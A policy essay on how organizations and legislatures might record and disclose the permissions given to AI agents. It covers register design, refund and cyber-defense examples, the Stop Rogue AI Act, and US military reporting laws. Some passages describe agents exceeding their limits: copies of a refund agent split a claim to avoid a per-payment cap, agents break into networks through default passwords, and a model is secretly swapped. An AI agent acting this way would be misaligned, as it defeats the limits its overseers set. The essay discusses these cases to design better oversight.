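The wording of a permission can still reveal less than it seems to. Deeks described an experiment in which researchers had 52 programmers turn a speed limit into software. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. The groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, because the programmers had to decide questions such as whether a few seconds of speeding counted. A legislature that learns only that an agent "may fine drivers who exceed the limit" therefore knows little about whom it will fine.

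Other critics question how new the problem is. At a panel covered by Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*, the law professor Martin Lederman asked whether accurate AI would differ in kind from the secret techniques intelligence agencies already use. Rozenshtein noted in the podcast that people also give false reasons for their decisions, sometimes without knowing it. Deeks answered that Congress can at least keep questioning a cabinet secretary. Even if the critics are right, the case for disclosing permissions still holds, because it rests on authority being granted in advance, as it was to Eisenhower's generals.

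Patel raises a more practical difficulty. Duties to notify Congress of covert actions or the use of force assume separate, identifiable events, whereas an AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously. This is a serious problem for reporting what agents do, but a smaller one for reporting their permissions, because an official grants or changes a permission on a particular date.

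### Enemies and cheats

As with nuclear predelegation, the risk that enemies will exploit a permission is a stronger reason to hide its details than to hide its existence. Suppose an agent on a military network may disconnect any server that shows certain signs of intrusion. Attackers who knew the signs could avoid them, or fake them so that the defenders shut down their own servers. But a competent attacker would already assume that agents are allowed to disconnect servers without asking.

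Pozen's remedy for deep secrets is to disclose them only in general terms. *Secret Law* (2018) proposes a similar principle for secret legal rules, "No Secrets About the Scope of Secret Law". However, the law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon warns that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct. If the public knows only that a permission exists, somebody with clearance still has to read its terms.

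Occasionally, even a general statement would reveal a capability that the enemy does not suspect. Publication would then have to wait, but confidential reporting could continue. Every additional reader adds some risk of a leak, but Deeks points out in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, a summary of her argument, that Congress already receives reports on offensive cyber operations. Notice of an agent's permission would seldom be more sensitive than those reports. Agencies may also overstate how much they need to keep secret. Patel notes that the government has released redacted opinions from the court that approves intelligence surveillance, and that these opinions revealed how some long-hidden programs worked.

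Cheats are a greater concern for civilian agencies and companies. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure seriously increases gaming only if four conditions are all met. The rule must use an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker wants to know. People must be able to change the feature the rule measures, and they must gain enough from the change to make it worthwhile. The change must also make them look more deserving without making them more deserving.

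A shop's refund agent that pays any claim up to $100 without review meets all four conditions. The size of a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true, customers choose the amount, they lose nothing by asking for $99, and doing so does not make a false claim true. The parking office is in a better position because drivers cannot change the amount of a fine. If it published its limit, though, a forger would still learn that no person looks at receipts for small fines.

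Both organizations could publish the kind of action permitted, the responsible official and how to appeal, while giving the exact limit only to auditors. They could also have a person check a random sample of small claims, so that knowing the limit would be less useful to a cheat. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret rule is sometimes the best available, when a rule that nobody could game would be too expensive or inaccurate. The danger of gaming justifies keeping the limit from a legislature only if its members are likely to pass it on to people making false claims.

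### Trade secrets

Companies object that disclosure would let competitors copy what they paid to develop. If that happened often, companies would invest less, and the public would eventually get worse systems. The concern is strongest when a government buys a finished product that the vendor also sells elsewhere.

The trade secret argument is much weaker when an agency builds its own system or pays for a custom design, because the public has already paid for its development. Cofone and Strandburg found that agencies sometimes invoke secrecy anyway. New York City's school officials, for example, have cited both trade secrets and the risk that parents would game the system to defend keeping their admissions lottery secret. Cofone and Strandburg see a conflict of interest, because officials are supposed to act for the public but secrecy can also protect them from criticism. Officials should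 therefore have to justify secrecy.

The limits of a permission are rarely a trade secret. The customer usually sets them, and a limit such as "may cancel fines of up to $100" involves no invention. The instructions a vendor wrote for a reviewing model might be a trade secret, but an auditor or a committee can see them under a confidentiality agreement. Trade secrecy therefore justifies some gaps in a public register, but not withholding the permission from a legislature.

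### The president's control of command

Presidents claim a constitutional right to withhold some information even from Congress. Trump signed the annual defense act in December 2025, but the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025) objected to many of its provisions. It listed 25 that called for information the president claimed a right to withhold on grounds including national security and the executive's private deliberations. Another provision, section 1638, restricted funds for the office of the Air Force secretary until the administration notified Congress that it had delegated certain authorities. In response, the statement cited the president's "exclusive constitutional authorities as Commander in Chief".

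The administration has since objected to other conditions on military decisions. In July, the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) on the next defense bill opposed a rule that would make the Defense Department send Congress its plans 60 days before certain changes to regional commands. The office argued that this infringed the president's role as commander in chief. Making a president wait 60 days, or barring spending until a notice goes out, does restrict the president as well as inform Congress.

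Unlike the fear of enemies or cheats, this objection also applies to confidential reports, but it is narrower than it sounds. A civilian agency that pays benefits or collects fines gets its powers from statutes, and the legislature that wrote those statutes can require reports on how the agency delegates its powers. Even for the armed forces, having to report a permission soon after granting it interferes with command much less than having to wait before granting it. The 2025 statement also allowed for advance notice where it is "feasible" and consistent with the president's authority.

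The dispute over the most sensitive military permissions is unsettled. Congress can withhold money or confirmations, but only if it suspects there is a permission to ask about. A president who rejects the arguments for disclosure could keep a permission secret for years, as several did with nuclear weapons. Congress may be unable to prevent this, but that does not show that the secrecy is wise.

### Reports that nobody uses

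Disclosure may not inform anyone. A large agency could truthfully list thousands of permissions, and readers could miss the dangerous ones among those given to calendar agents and spelling checkers. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on AI disclosures under Europe's data protection law that found them often vague, incomplete or impossible to act on. Patel fears that public explanations of military AI could likewise be boilerplate, and asks whether legislators and their staff have the expertise to evaluate more detailed material.

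A useless report can be worse than none, because the agency can later say that it disclosed the permission and nobody complained. Experts can read reports on the public's behalf, but they may have conflicts of interest. An auditor paid by the company it audits, for instance, has a reason not to examine it too closely. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that no arrangement of such intermediaries is perfect.

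Legislators may also understand a report and still do nothing. Rozenshtein doubted that Congress would restrain military AI while both parties see it as part of a contest with China. Deeks said he might well be right, and hoped that more cautious allies would provide some of the pressure.

These criticisms apply as much to confidential reports as to published ones, and perhaps more, because confidential reports have fewer readers who could spot what the committee missed. But they are better reasons to improve the reports than to abandon them. Few people read a whole land register, yet it is useful to someone buying a particular house. A permission register could also help a driver who has received a particular fine. Legislators need something shorter, such as a list of the permissions that could lead to deaths, large financial losses or the loss of legal rights, with recent changes marked.

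Another objection is that such lists take work to compile. In the same July statement, the Office of Management and Budget called proposed rules on autonomous weapons and AI decision support "overly bureaucratic". It argued that measures of "human involvement" are hard to define and that the rules would delay weapons that could save American lives. The point about definitions is fair. A list of the actions an agent may take without approval is easier to produce than a score for human involvement, though still difficult where a reviewing model decides case by case. As for the burden, an organization has to know what its agents may do in order to supervise them at all, so if it cannot produce the list, it also has a problem with supervision.

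### Permissions that nobody writes down

If every written permission goes to a committee, cautious officials have a reason to write less down. That is easy with human delegates, because an experienced general can act on a hint. An AI agent needs settings and credentials before it can do anything, so some record of its access will usually exist. Officials are therefore more likely to write vague permissions than to leave them unwritten. One might give an agent a powerful login, tell it to "resolve routine complaints", and report only that instruction.

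Confidential reporting has this problem as much as publication does, and possibly more when the reports go to a hostile committee. Section 301 offers part of an answer because it allows delegation only in writing. A rule for agents could go further by treating any action outside a recorded permission as unauthorized and holding the official who deployed the agent responsible for it. Officials would then have a reason to state the scope in full, but also to state it too broadly. To discourage that, the rule would have to require them to report the agent's effective authority, taken from its actual settings and credentials, next to the written permission. A committee could then see, for example, that an agent permitted to "resolve routine complaints" had a login able to cancel every fine in the city, and ask about the difference.

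## Recording permissions and deciding who sees each part

A committee can compare an agent's written permission with its effective authority only if a permission register records both. Compiling the register mostly means searching through product settings, logins and old memoranda that nobody may ever have read together. Once the register exists, the organization can decide who sees each field.

### Building the register

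Recording permissions starts with finding the agents. Congressman Gottheimer's office points out in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that employees can activate agents, vendors can deploy them, and others come inside third-party software. No single search will find them all. Access systems show which logins belong to software, invoices show which departments pay AI companies, and network records show which machines contact outside models. Managers can also ask their staff, preferably with a promise not to punish anyone who admits to running an unapproved agent.

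Comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how many agents both missed. Suppose an organization finds 60 agents through access records and 50 through invoices, with 40 on both lists, so it knows of 70 in total. The invoices led to 40 of the 60 agents in the access records, or two-thirds. If the 50 agents found through invoices are also two-thirds of all agents, the total is 75, and five are still missing. The true number will be higher if both searches tend to miss the same agents, such as those that employees run on personal accounts.

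Staff then list every password, key and token each agent can use and check what each one allows in the system that accepts it, since a login named "read-only" may still allow changes. They also collect all written terms and settings that give the agent permission, including policies, contracts, approval modes and the agent's own instructions.

Staff next record sub-delegation, including which other agents each agent can start or call, what access it passes on, and whether the chain extends outside the organization. Arbel and colleagues cite a commercial model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. A sensible rule is that a sub-agent never holds more authority than the agent that started it and loses its authority when that agent does. Anything the sub-agent spends should count toward that agent's limit.

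Every entry must also name two people, the grantor and the responsible official. The grantor is the person who had the power to give the permission and gave it. The responsible official answers for the permission now and can stop the agent. They may be the same person at first, but grantors change jobs. Sometimes staff will find no grantor, because the permission came from a vendor's default setting. An official with the necessary power should then either adopt the permission or switch it off.

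The scope has to be precise enough for someone to tell when an agent has exceeded it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an identity system for agents, lists three ways an agent can exceed its delegated authority: using a permission nobody gave it, spending more than its budget, or acting after its time has run out. A reader could detect only the first from an entry that gives just a class of action, such as "pays refunds", so the entry also needs a total budget and an end date.

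Finally, the entry states who can revoke the permission, what they must do, how long it takes, and what happens to unfinished work. Somebody should test the procedure before an emergency. Revocation is easiest when each agent has its own credential. Arbel and colleagues give the example of an office messaging service, where a company can cancel the access token on one employee's stolen laptop without disturbing anyone else.

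### A refund agent that can pay $600,000 a day

Suppose a state-owned railroad uses an agent to refund passengers whose trains were late. The agent may pay up to $200 per refund without approval, and the payment system lets it make 3,000 payments a day, so it could pay out $600,000 a day. Legislators who hear only about the $200 limit are unlikely to worry.

On an ordinary day the agent might pay 400 claims averaging $35, or $14,000. A daily cap of $25,000 would leave room for a busy day and cut the largest possible loss to one twenty-fourth. Once the agent reached the cap, the remaining claims would wait for a person. If a storm delayed every train, claims would reach the cap by mid-morning, so the register should also state who may raise the cap and for how long.

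The cap works only if the payment system enforces it. Suppose that, to save time, the railroad gave the agent the accounts department's login, which can make payments of up to $5,000. The agent's written limit is still $200 per claim and $25,000 per day, but the login would let it pay out $15 million a day at 3,000 payments a day. A second agent, which compensates passengers for lost luggage, uses the same login. The payment records show only the login, so nobody can tell from them which agent made a wrong payment.

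Sub-agents can also raise an agent's effective authority, even if the login has the right limit. If the refund agent starts five copies of itself on a busy day, and the payment system allows each copy 3,000 payments, the six agents together can pay $3.6 million. They can also get around the $200 limit on a single payment. If a passenger claims $900, five agents can settle the claim with four payments of $200 and one of $100. An agent instructed to settle claims quickly could do this without being dishonest. To prevent it, the railroad should apply the $200 limit to each claim instead of each payment, and the daily cap to all the copies together.

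Before the railroad fixed any of this, its register entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Class of action | Refund fares for late or canceled trains |
| Agents covered | Refund agent and copies of itself; no limit on number |
| Grantor | Chief financial officer |
| Responsible official | Head of passenger claims |
| Written ceiling | $200 per claim; $25,000 per day in total |
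| Trigger for payment without approval | Train at least 60 minutes late; photo of a ticket for that train; no earlier claim for the journey |
| Detection threshold | Fourth claim to one bank account within 30 days goes to a person |
| Credential | Accounts department's payment login, shared with staff and the luggage agent |
| Effective authority | $5,000 per payment; at least 3,000 payments a day; no daily cap |
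| Dates | January 1 to June 30, 2027 |
| Revocation | Cancel the shared login, which also stops staff payments |

Recording both the written ceiling and the effective authority makes the mismatch between them easy to see. The railroad can remove most of it by giving the refund agent its own login and setting both limits in the payment system. The agent would then also be easier to stop, because a manager could do so without halting the accounts department.

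### Counting agents, credentials or permissions

The railroad might run 40 copies of its refund agent on a quiet day and 400 after a storm. Suppose it has now given them two logins of their own, one for payments and one for timetable records, and two permissions, to refund fares and to issue travel vouchers. A register of agents would grow from 40 lines to 400, nearly all of them identical, while a register of credentials or of permissions would stay at two lines.

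Ramil and colleagues explain that agents are hard to count because people can copy and retire them at machine speed, and no one can reliably tell one agent from thousands with the same structure. They propose giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, tied to a fingerprint of its model, a record of its behavior and a time-limited delegation from a responsible human. These identities would be valuable in a log of actions, where an investigator needs to know exactly which copy paid a false claim, but they would not help a legislator who wants to know what the railroad has authorized.

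Listing permissions by credential is practical because a security team can produce much of the list automatically, and canceling a credential cuts off the access that came with it. But the list shows only what each login can do, and several agents with different permissions may share one login.

Listing by permission answers the legislator's question most directly, and the list stays short however many copies of an agent are running. But someone has to decide what counts as one permission. An agency could list a dozen powers as the single entry "resolves passenger complaints", or split one power into fifty entries that nobody will read. A workable rule is to start a new entry whenever the class of action, the grantor or the responsible official differs.

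The permission should probably be the main entry, with the credentials listed under it. The entry can list the agents as a type, with the maximum number of copies that may run at once. It should also name the model, because a different model may behave differently under the same permission. Ramil and colleagues treat secretly replacing an agent's model as a distinct threat, since the agent keeps its name and reputation while a different model makes its decisions.

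### Permissions that a stranger can check

People who deal with an agent also need to know what it is permitted to do. A company that sells $8,000 of office chairs to a purchasing agent wants to know whether the buyer will honor the order. With human employees, the answer can depend on facts the seller cannot see, such as what the board approved or what a manager said in private. Arbel and colleagues propose a public registry that would let the seller check.

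The proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a legal entity that people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The law would treat anything an agent did with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act, so nobody would have to decide whether seventeen copies of an agent were one agent or seventeen.

The system would work in four steps:

1. The A-corp's owners give a managing agent a master key, a secret code that lets it sign actions for the company.
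2. The managing agent issues narrower tokens to other agents. One might be able to inspect network settings without changing them, while another could buy things for up to $100.
3. The public registry records the limits of each permission and ties them to a key. For example, an agent might trade one kind of asset but not another, commit the company to at most $10,000, operate only in a named market, and stop on a given date.
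4. The seller's software checks the agent's signature and the proposed deal against the registry. A deal outside the limits fails, much as a card payment fails when it exceeds the cardholder's credit.

Investigators can also trace each signature back through the tokens to the master key and its owners. Arbel and colleagues note that websites already prove their identity to browsers in a similar way, billions of times a day. The registry does not exist, but they suggest that states could create it by extending their existing company registries.

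They do not expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials first, and a seller of illegal goods would rather not know who is buying. So they would eventually require agents that take economically significant actions to register, and require businesses to check them. A lighter rule could cover only high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

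This would help sellers, who would learn the limits before relying on them. It would do less to control the total the company owes. If sixty sellers each accept a $10,000 order from the same agent, every check can succeed and the company still owes $600,000. Someone has to keep a running total, as with the railroad's refunds. The checks also work only if the other side makes them. In the fictional case that Arbel and colleagues use, agents got into nearby networks by entering default passwords, and a router that accepts a default password will not check a registry.

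Where publishing a ceiling would help cheats, as with refunds, the registry could keep the number secret and disclose only whether a proposed transaction is within it. But someone who could ask unlimited questions about whole-dollar amounts up to $10,000 would find the ceiling in at most 14 questions by halving the range each time. The registry would therefore have to accept questions only about real transactions, or limit how many anyone could ask.

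Under the proposal, the seller would learn which A-corp it was dealing with but not necessarily which people owned it, just as a shop accepts a card while only the bank knows whose it is. Investigators could obtain the owners' names through legal process. A permission register can likewise be divided according to who may see each part.

### Who should see which part of the refund record

The railroad's record could go to the public, to a legislative committee that reads it in confidence, and to an auditor. The committee sees everything the public sees, and the auditor sees everything the committee sees. The railroad therefore has to choose only the widest audience for each field.

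The public should know that the permission exists, who is responsible for it and what kind of action it covers. Passengers need this information to contest a refused claim, and none of it makes fraud noticeably easier.

The ceiling has two parts, which should go to different audiences. The $25,000 daily cap can be public, because it shows taxpayers the most they could lose in a day and gives little help to a cheat. The $200 limit per claim would help a cheat much more, so only the committee and the auditor should see it.

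The exact trigger for a refund should also be disclosed to the committee but not the public. It determines when the agent pays without asking anyone, and here a photo of a ticket is enough, which a forger could exploit. Legislators should know this because they may think the railroad is being careless. The rule on who is entitled to a refund must be public, since passengers need it to claim.

The detection threshold should go only to the auditor. A fraudster who knew that a person reviews the fourth claim to one bank account would open a new account after the third. The committee needs to know that such thresholds exist and whether the auditor found that they work, but has little use for the number.

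The full register needs its own protection because an intruder could use it to learn which agents hold powerful logins and where their limits are loose. It should therefore identify credentials without containing the passwords or keys. The railroad should also keep the public fields in a separate file, because staff who had to black out the full record for each request would eventually miss something.

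### What moves for a cyber-defense agent

Now return to the agent that may disconnect servers showing signs of intrusion, and suppose that it protects a defense department's own network. It may disconnect at most 20 servers an hour, and it may never touch a short list of servers that run essential equipment. Several fields now move to a narrower audience:

| Field | Widest audience for the refund agent | Widest audience for the cyber-defense agent |
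|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public | Public in general terms; committee for each network |
| Responsible official | Public | Public by office; committee by name |
| Class of action | Public | Public, if it covers only the department's own machines |
| Ceiling | Public for the daily total; committee for the amount per claim | Committee |
| Exact trigger | Committee | Auditor; committee in outline |
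| Detection thresholds | Auditor | Auditor, on the department's premises |

The department can announce that agents may disconnect its servers, but it withholds the list of networks that have such an agent because the list would also show which networks do not. The public version also leaves out the responsible official's name, since attackers could target that person with forged messages. It gives the title of the office instead, which is enough for the public to know who must answer questions.

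An attacker who knew that the agent could disconnect only 20 servers an hour could fake intrusions on 20 unimportant ones, then attack another while the agent had no allowance left. The list of exempt servers would show where an intruder could stay without being disconnected. The committee still needs the limit and the list, because they determine how much damage a mistaken or deceived agent could do. At 20 servers an hour, it could disconnect 160 during an eight-hour night. If the department has 2,000 servers, that is 8% of them, and legislators can ask whether the department could still operate without them.

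Here the auditor sees the exact trigger instead of the committee, because a leak would do more harm than in the railroad's case. A fraudster who learns the railroad's trigger can steal a few hundred dollars at a time, and random checks may catch the fraud. An attacker who learns the signs the agent looks for may need to avoid them only once. The committee can work with an outline, for instance that the agent reacts to unusual data transfers, and the number of times it disconnected a healthy server. The auditor, who needs both a clearance and technical skill, examines the rule itself and the thresholds.

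These restrictions should have an end date. Attackers can learn some of the trigger by imitating an intrusion and watching whether the server disappears. Once they know it, secrecy only hides the department's mistakes. Whoever restricts a field should record the reason and a date on which someone else will review the restriction.

If the agent could also act on computers outside the department, even the class of action might have to be kept secret. The committee would then have a greater need to know, because a mistake could damage another country's systems.

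The US House of Representatives has supported a similar division between public and restricted material. By voice vote, it adopted Representative Carson of Indiana's amendment to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which is listed in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The amendment would require the Defense Department to publish an unclassified summary of each semiannual report on its policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", so the department would largely decide how much the public learns.

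### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The bill would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to write standards for discovering, verifying and controlling agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that NIST would have a year after enactment to do so.

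The standards would call for a continuous, machine-readable inventory of all agents on an organization's systems. Organizations would also verify who built and operates each agent, keep tamper-proof logs of its actions, watch for agents that exceed their approved limits, and be able to revoke an agent's access at any time. These measures would supply much of what a permission register needs, especially at the first step, when organizations may not know which agents they have.

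For most organizations the standards would be voluntary. According to Congressman Gottheimer's office, federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Axios describes a slightly weaker duty for contractors, reporting that the bill would "push for" those bidding for new work to meet the standards. The railroad in the example could probably ignore the standards unless it was also a federal contractor.

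An inventory of agents is still not a register of permissions. Neither account of the bill mentions a grantor, a ceiling or an expiry date, although an organization could hardly detect an agent outside its "approved limits" without writing the limits down. The accounts also don't mention giving the inventory to Congress or the public. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, Gottheimer says that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent". The license plate he also mentions is a closer comparison, because a plate helps the police find out whose car it is, whereas a driver's license also shows which vehicles the holder may drive and until when.

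The bill's supporters include the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which stand to gain if organizations have to track their agents. The inventory could still be worthwhile, but NIST would need to make sure that small agencies could comply without buying an expensive product. Open standards would help, and Infoblox praised the bill for favoring them over proprietary platforms. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes a separate proposal on agents that people designate to act for them online.

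The Stop Rogue AI Act is not law. Gottheimer's office announced the bill's introduction on September 9, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills that had been announced but not formally introduced. The House was then about to leave for the midterm elections. If the bill has not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

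Gottheimer also sought to add a related amendment on AI agents to the annual defense bill. Members had until June 18 to submit amendments, according to House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026). The House Republican Cloakroom lists five floor amendments under Gottheimer's name, but none concerns AI agents, so the House probably never voted on the proposal unless another member offered it.

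The defense bill is also unfinished. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, with the two chambers still to agree on a text and Democrats about to take control of both. In early December, a headline carried with Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* called support for the bill "tenuous". For now, neither proposal requires anyone to keep an inventory of agents.

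## Reporting military and intelligence permissions to legislators

The US Congress already requires the Defense Department to report some of what it lets weapons and software do without a human deciding each time. Three laws passed since December 2023 cover autonomous weapons and several others cover cyber operations, but many military AI agents fall outside all of them.

### Four ways for a legislature to find out

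A legislature can require the executive to get its approval beforehand, to notify it within a fixed time, to send it a periodic report, or to answer when it asks. Suppose a defense department gives an agent a new standing permission on January 2, and the agent acts under it 1,000 times a day. A legislature with a right of approval learns of the permission before the agent uses it. One that gets notice within 30 days may not learn of it until February 1, after about 30,000 actions. An annual report on December 31 could come after more than 360,000 actions, and a legislature that has to ask may never find out.

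Requiring legislators' approval gives them the most control, because they can refuse or insist on a stricter limit. It also takes the most time, and members who voted for a permission may be reluctant to criticize it later. In the United States, it would raise the most constitutional problems, because the president would have to wait for Congress. It suits a small number of grave permissions.

Notification reaches members while officials still remember why they granted the permission, and before anyone has come to depend on it. A committee can then hold a hearing or withhold money, although notification comes too late to prevent the first month of use.

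A periodic report is out of date when it arrives, but it can show the total number of permissions. A committee that read twelve notices over a year, one at a time, might find each one reasonable and not notice that the number of permissions had doubled. An annual list also helps the committee spot notices the department failed to send, since it may include a permission that no member remembers being told about.

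Disclosure on request lets legislators choose their questions and follow up on the answers, which is valuable after an accident, but the executive can delay its answers.

### What the Pentagon must report about autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The United States does not prohibit such weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This may mean deciding when, where and why to use the weapon instead of approving each shot, so a commander who activates one gives it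 a standing permission to attack.

Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

Congress attached reporting duties to the directive in three successive annual defense acts. The duty in the fiscal year 2024 act covers changes to the directive. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires an annual report on the weapons. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* added section 130g to Title 10 of the U.S. Code, and that section requires notice of waivers.

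| Duty | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a change to the directive (fiscal 2024, section 251) | 30 days after the change | What changed and why |
| Report on approval and deployment (fiscal 2025, section 1066) | December 31 each year from 2025; duty ends December 31, 2029 | Lists of weapons approved, excused from review, under review and not approved, with dates for approvals and waivers |
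| Notice of a waiver (10 U.S.C. 130g) | 30 days after the waiver | Reason, description of the weapon or technology, expected duration |

All three go to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. The annual report and the waiver notice must be unclassified, but either may include a classified annex that only people with clearance can read. The 2025 law also extended the annual lists to legal reviews, so Congress should now learn when someone excuses a weapon from one.

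Under these deadlines, Congress learns within 30 days that a weapon's senior review was waived, but it may wait almost a year to learn that a weapon passed review. The requirement to notify Congress of waivers has no end date, while the annual report, which lists approved weapons, will end after 2029 unless Congress extends it.

The first annual report was due by December 31, 2025. The Congressional Research Service updated its primer nearly three months later and described the requirement, but did not mention whether the department had met it. It also noted that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing, or had developed, lethal autonomous weapons. The law requires the department to send the report to four committees but does not require anyone to publish it, so the department could deliver it or miss the deadline without the public knowing. The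 second report is due at the end of December 2026. Any member of the four committees could ask the department whether it delivered the first report and make the answer public.

Even a punctual and complete report would leave out the most important part of the permission, which is what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. Section 1066 is about "approval and deployment", but none of its four lists has to show where the forces have deployed a weapon. Suppose senior officials approve a patrol drone in March. In June an admiral orders 40 of the drones to guard a strait for two weeks and to attack any fast boat that comes within three miles of a US ship. The annual report would give the drone's name and the date in March, but none of the three laws requires the department to report the admiral's order.

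The lists can also leave out changes made after a weapon was approved. The directive requires new testing when a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, but the annual report only has to give the date of the original approval. A committee could see a 2026 approval for a weapon that now runs on 2028 software.

### The agents outside these reports

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. It also exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. Ships' guns that fire automatically on incoming missiles are therefore unlikely to appear among the approved weapons, even though letting them do so is one of the oldest standing permissions that armed forces give to machines.

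The exclusion of systems that are not weapons probably matters more for AI agents. An agent that reads intelligence and proposes targets does not fire anything, but if an officer has two minutes to consider 50 proposals, the agent may have more influence over who dies than the missile's guidance software. An agent that orders ammunition or reroutes supply convoys can also affect a battle without anyone calling it a weapon.

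The House Armed Services Committee wants to bring some of these systems under the directive. Its draft of the next defense act would cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" and noted that the department had used such systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran. He said they are hard to oversee because planning a strike normally takes many people with different expertise, who check one another as they work, but an AI system may combine their tasks in a way that nobody can follow.

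Other documents can change what AI may do without amending the directive. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. Bloomberg obtained the revision, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision describes people as initiating actions in current practice, but it also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the public can read only a version from 2018.

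This doctrine describes a possible future and does not itself grant permissions, but legislators could use such a document to learn which permissions to expect. The duty to report changes applies only to Directive 3000.09, not to the doctrine. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is true of every weapon, the list of approved autonomous weapons might be empty. The official may also have meant something narrower, since some autonomous weapons use no AI. Publishing the number of weapons on the list would help to clarify what the official meant.

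Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A department that has to report only lethal autonomous weapons has a reason to classify a borderline system as semi-autonomous. A duty to report whether a machine may take a given action without a person approving it, whatever the system is called, would be harder to avoid.

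### Cyber operations and NSPM-13

Cyber operations have separate rules. Under section 395 of Title 10, the secretary of defense must notify the defense committees in writing of a "sensitive military cyber operation" within 48 hours. The term covers offensive and defensive operations aimed at a foreign country or terrorist organization that US forces are not openly fighting. It applies only if the operation carries a substantial risk, such as a medium or high chance of political retaliation or wider damage, or if the secretary chooses to report it anyway.

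Section 396 requires the secretary to notify the committees within 48 hours after the armed forces use an approved cyber capability as a weapon. Every quarter, the committees also receive the combined results of the department's legal reviews of such capabilities. Neither section applies to covert action, which the intelligence committees oversee.

These duties require faster reporting than the ones for autonomous weapons, but they mostly cover operations, not the permissions behind them. Suppose an agent has standing permission to disable servers that a foreign military is using to attack American networks, and it does so 300 times in a weekend. The department could count this as 300 operations or one. The 48 hours run from the operation, so officials who treated the campaign as one ongoing operation could argue that the period had not begun. A committee that knew about the standing permission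 would not depend on how officials counted the operations.

Congress has already had trouble obtaining the text of a standing permission given to people rather than AI agents. In 2018 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), a classified directive that let the president delegate authority over certain cyber operations to the secretary of defense. The armed forces could then carry out some operations without going through the White House each time. Officials announced the policy that September, but the White House would not show Congress the directive.

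Members of Congress asked for the document and did not get it. Congress then used the defense act for fiscal year 2020 to demand it, and members waited more than 17 months in all before they could read it. They knew that the document existed, and they could put their demand in a bill that the president wanted to sign. A single legislator asking without such a bill would probably have waited longer.

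Section 1642 of the same act comes closer to requiring the secretary to report a permission. The secretary must notify the armed services committees within 15 days of the president delegating authority over military cyber operations, and again within 15 days of approving a plan to use that authority. The second notice must describe the activities and their military objectives, and list the countries where they may take place. A permission register would contain much of the same information. The section does not specifically require the secretary to state which decisions the armed forces have handed to software, but Congress could add that requirement in one sentence.

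The table applies these rules to some hypothetical systems:

| System | What the autonomous-weapons and cyber laws require |
|---|---|
| Drone that selects and attacks targets | Entry in the annual report; notice within 30 days if it received a waiver |
| Supervised ship's gun in automatic mode | Probably nothing |
| Agent that proposes targets to an officer | Nothing |
| Agent that disconnects servers on the department's own network | Nothing |
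| Agent that disables a foreign military's servers | Notice within 48 hours of a sensitive operation or the use of a cyber weapon; notice within 15 days of a presidential delegation |
| Agent that orders ammunition | Nothing |

Congress can still ask about any of the six, and other briefings and budget documents it receives may mention them. But for four of the six, these laws are unlikely to make the department raise the subject before Congress asks.

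### Classified annexes and closed committees

A classified annex lets a department report details that an enemy could use. But neither section 1066 nor section 130g sets a minimum for the unclassified part of the report, so the department could send a one-page letter that refers the reader to the annex for everything. Section 130g also lets the secretary decide when an annex is necessary.

Congress could fix this by requiring the unclassified part of the report to give numbers, such as four weapons approved, six waivers and two under review. An enemy would learn very little from these figures, but if the previous year's report had shown one waiver, voters and journalists would know to ask why the department was skipping so many reviews. The law should also require the department to publish the unclassified part, since it can otherwise remain in a committee's files.

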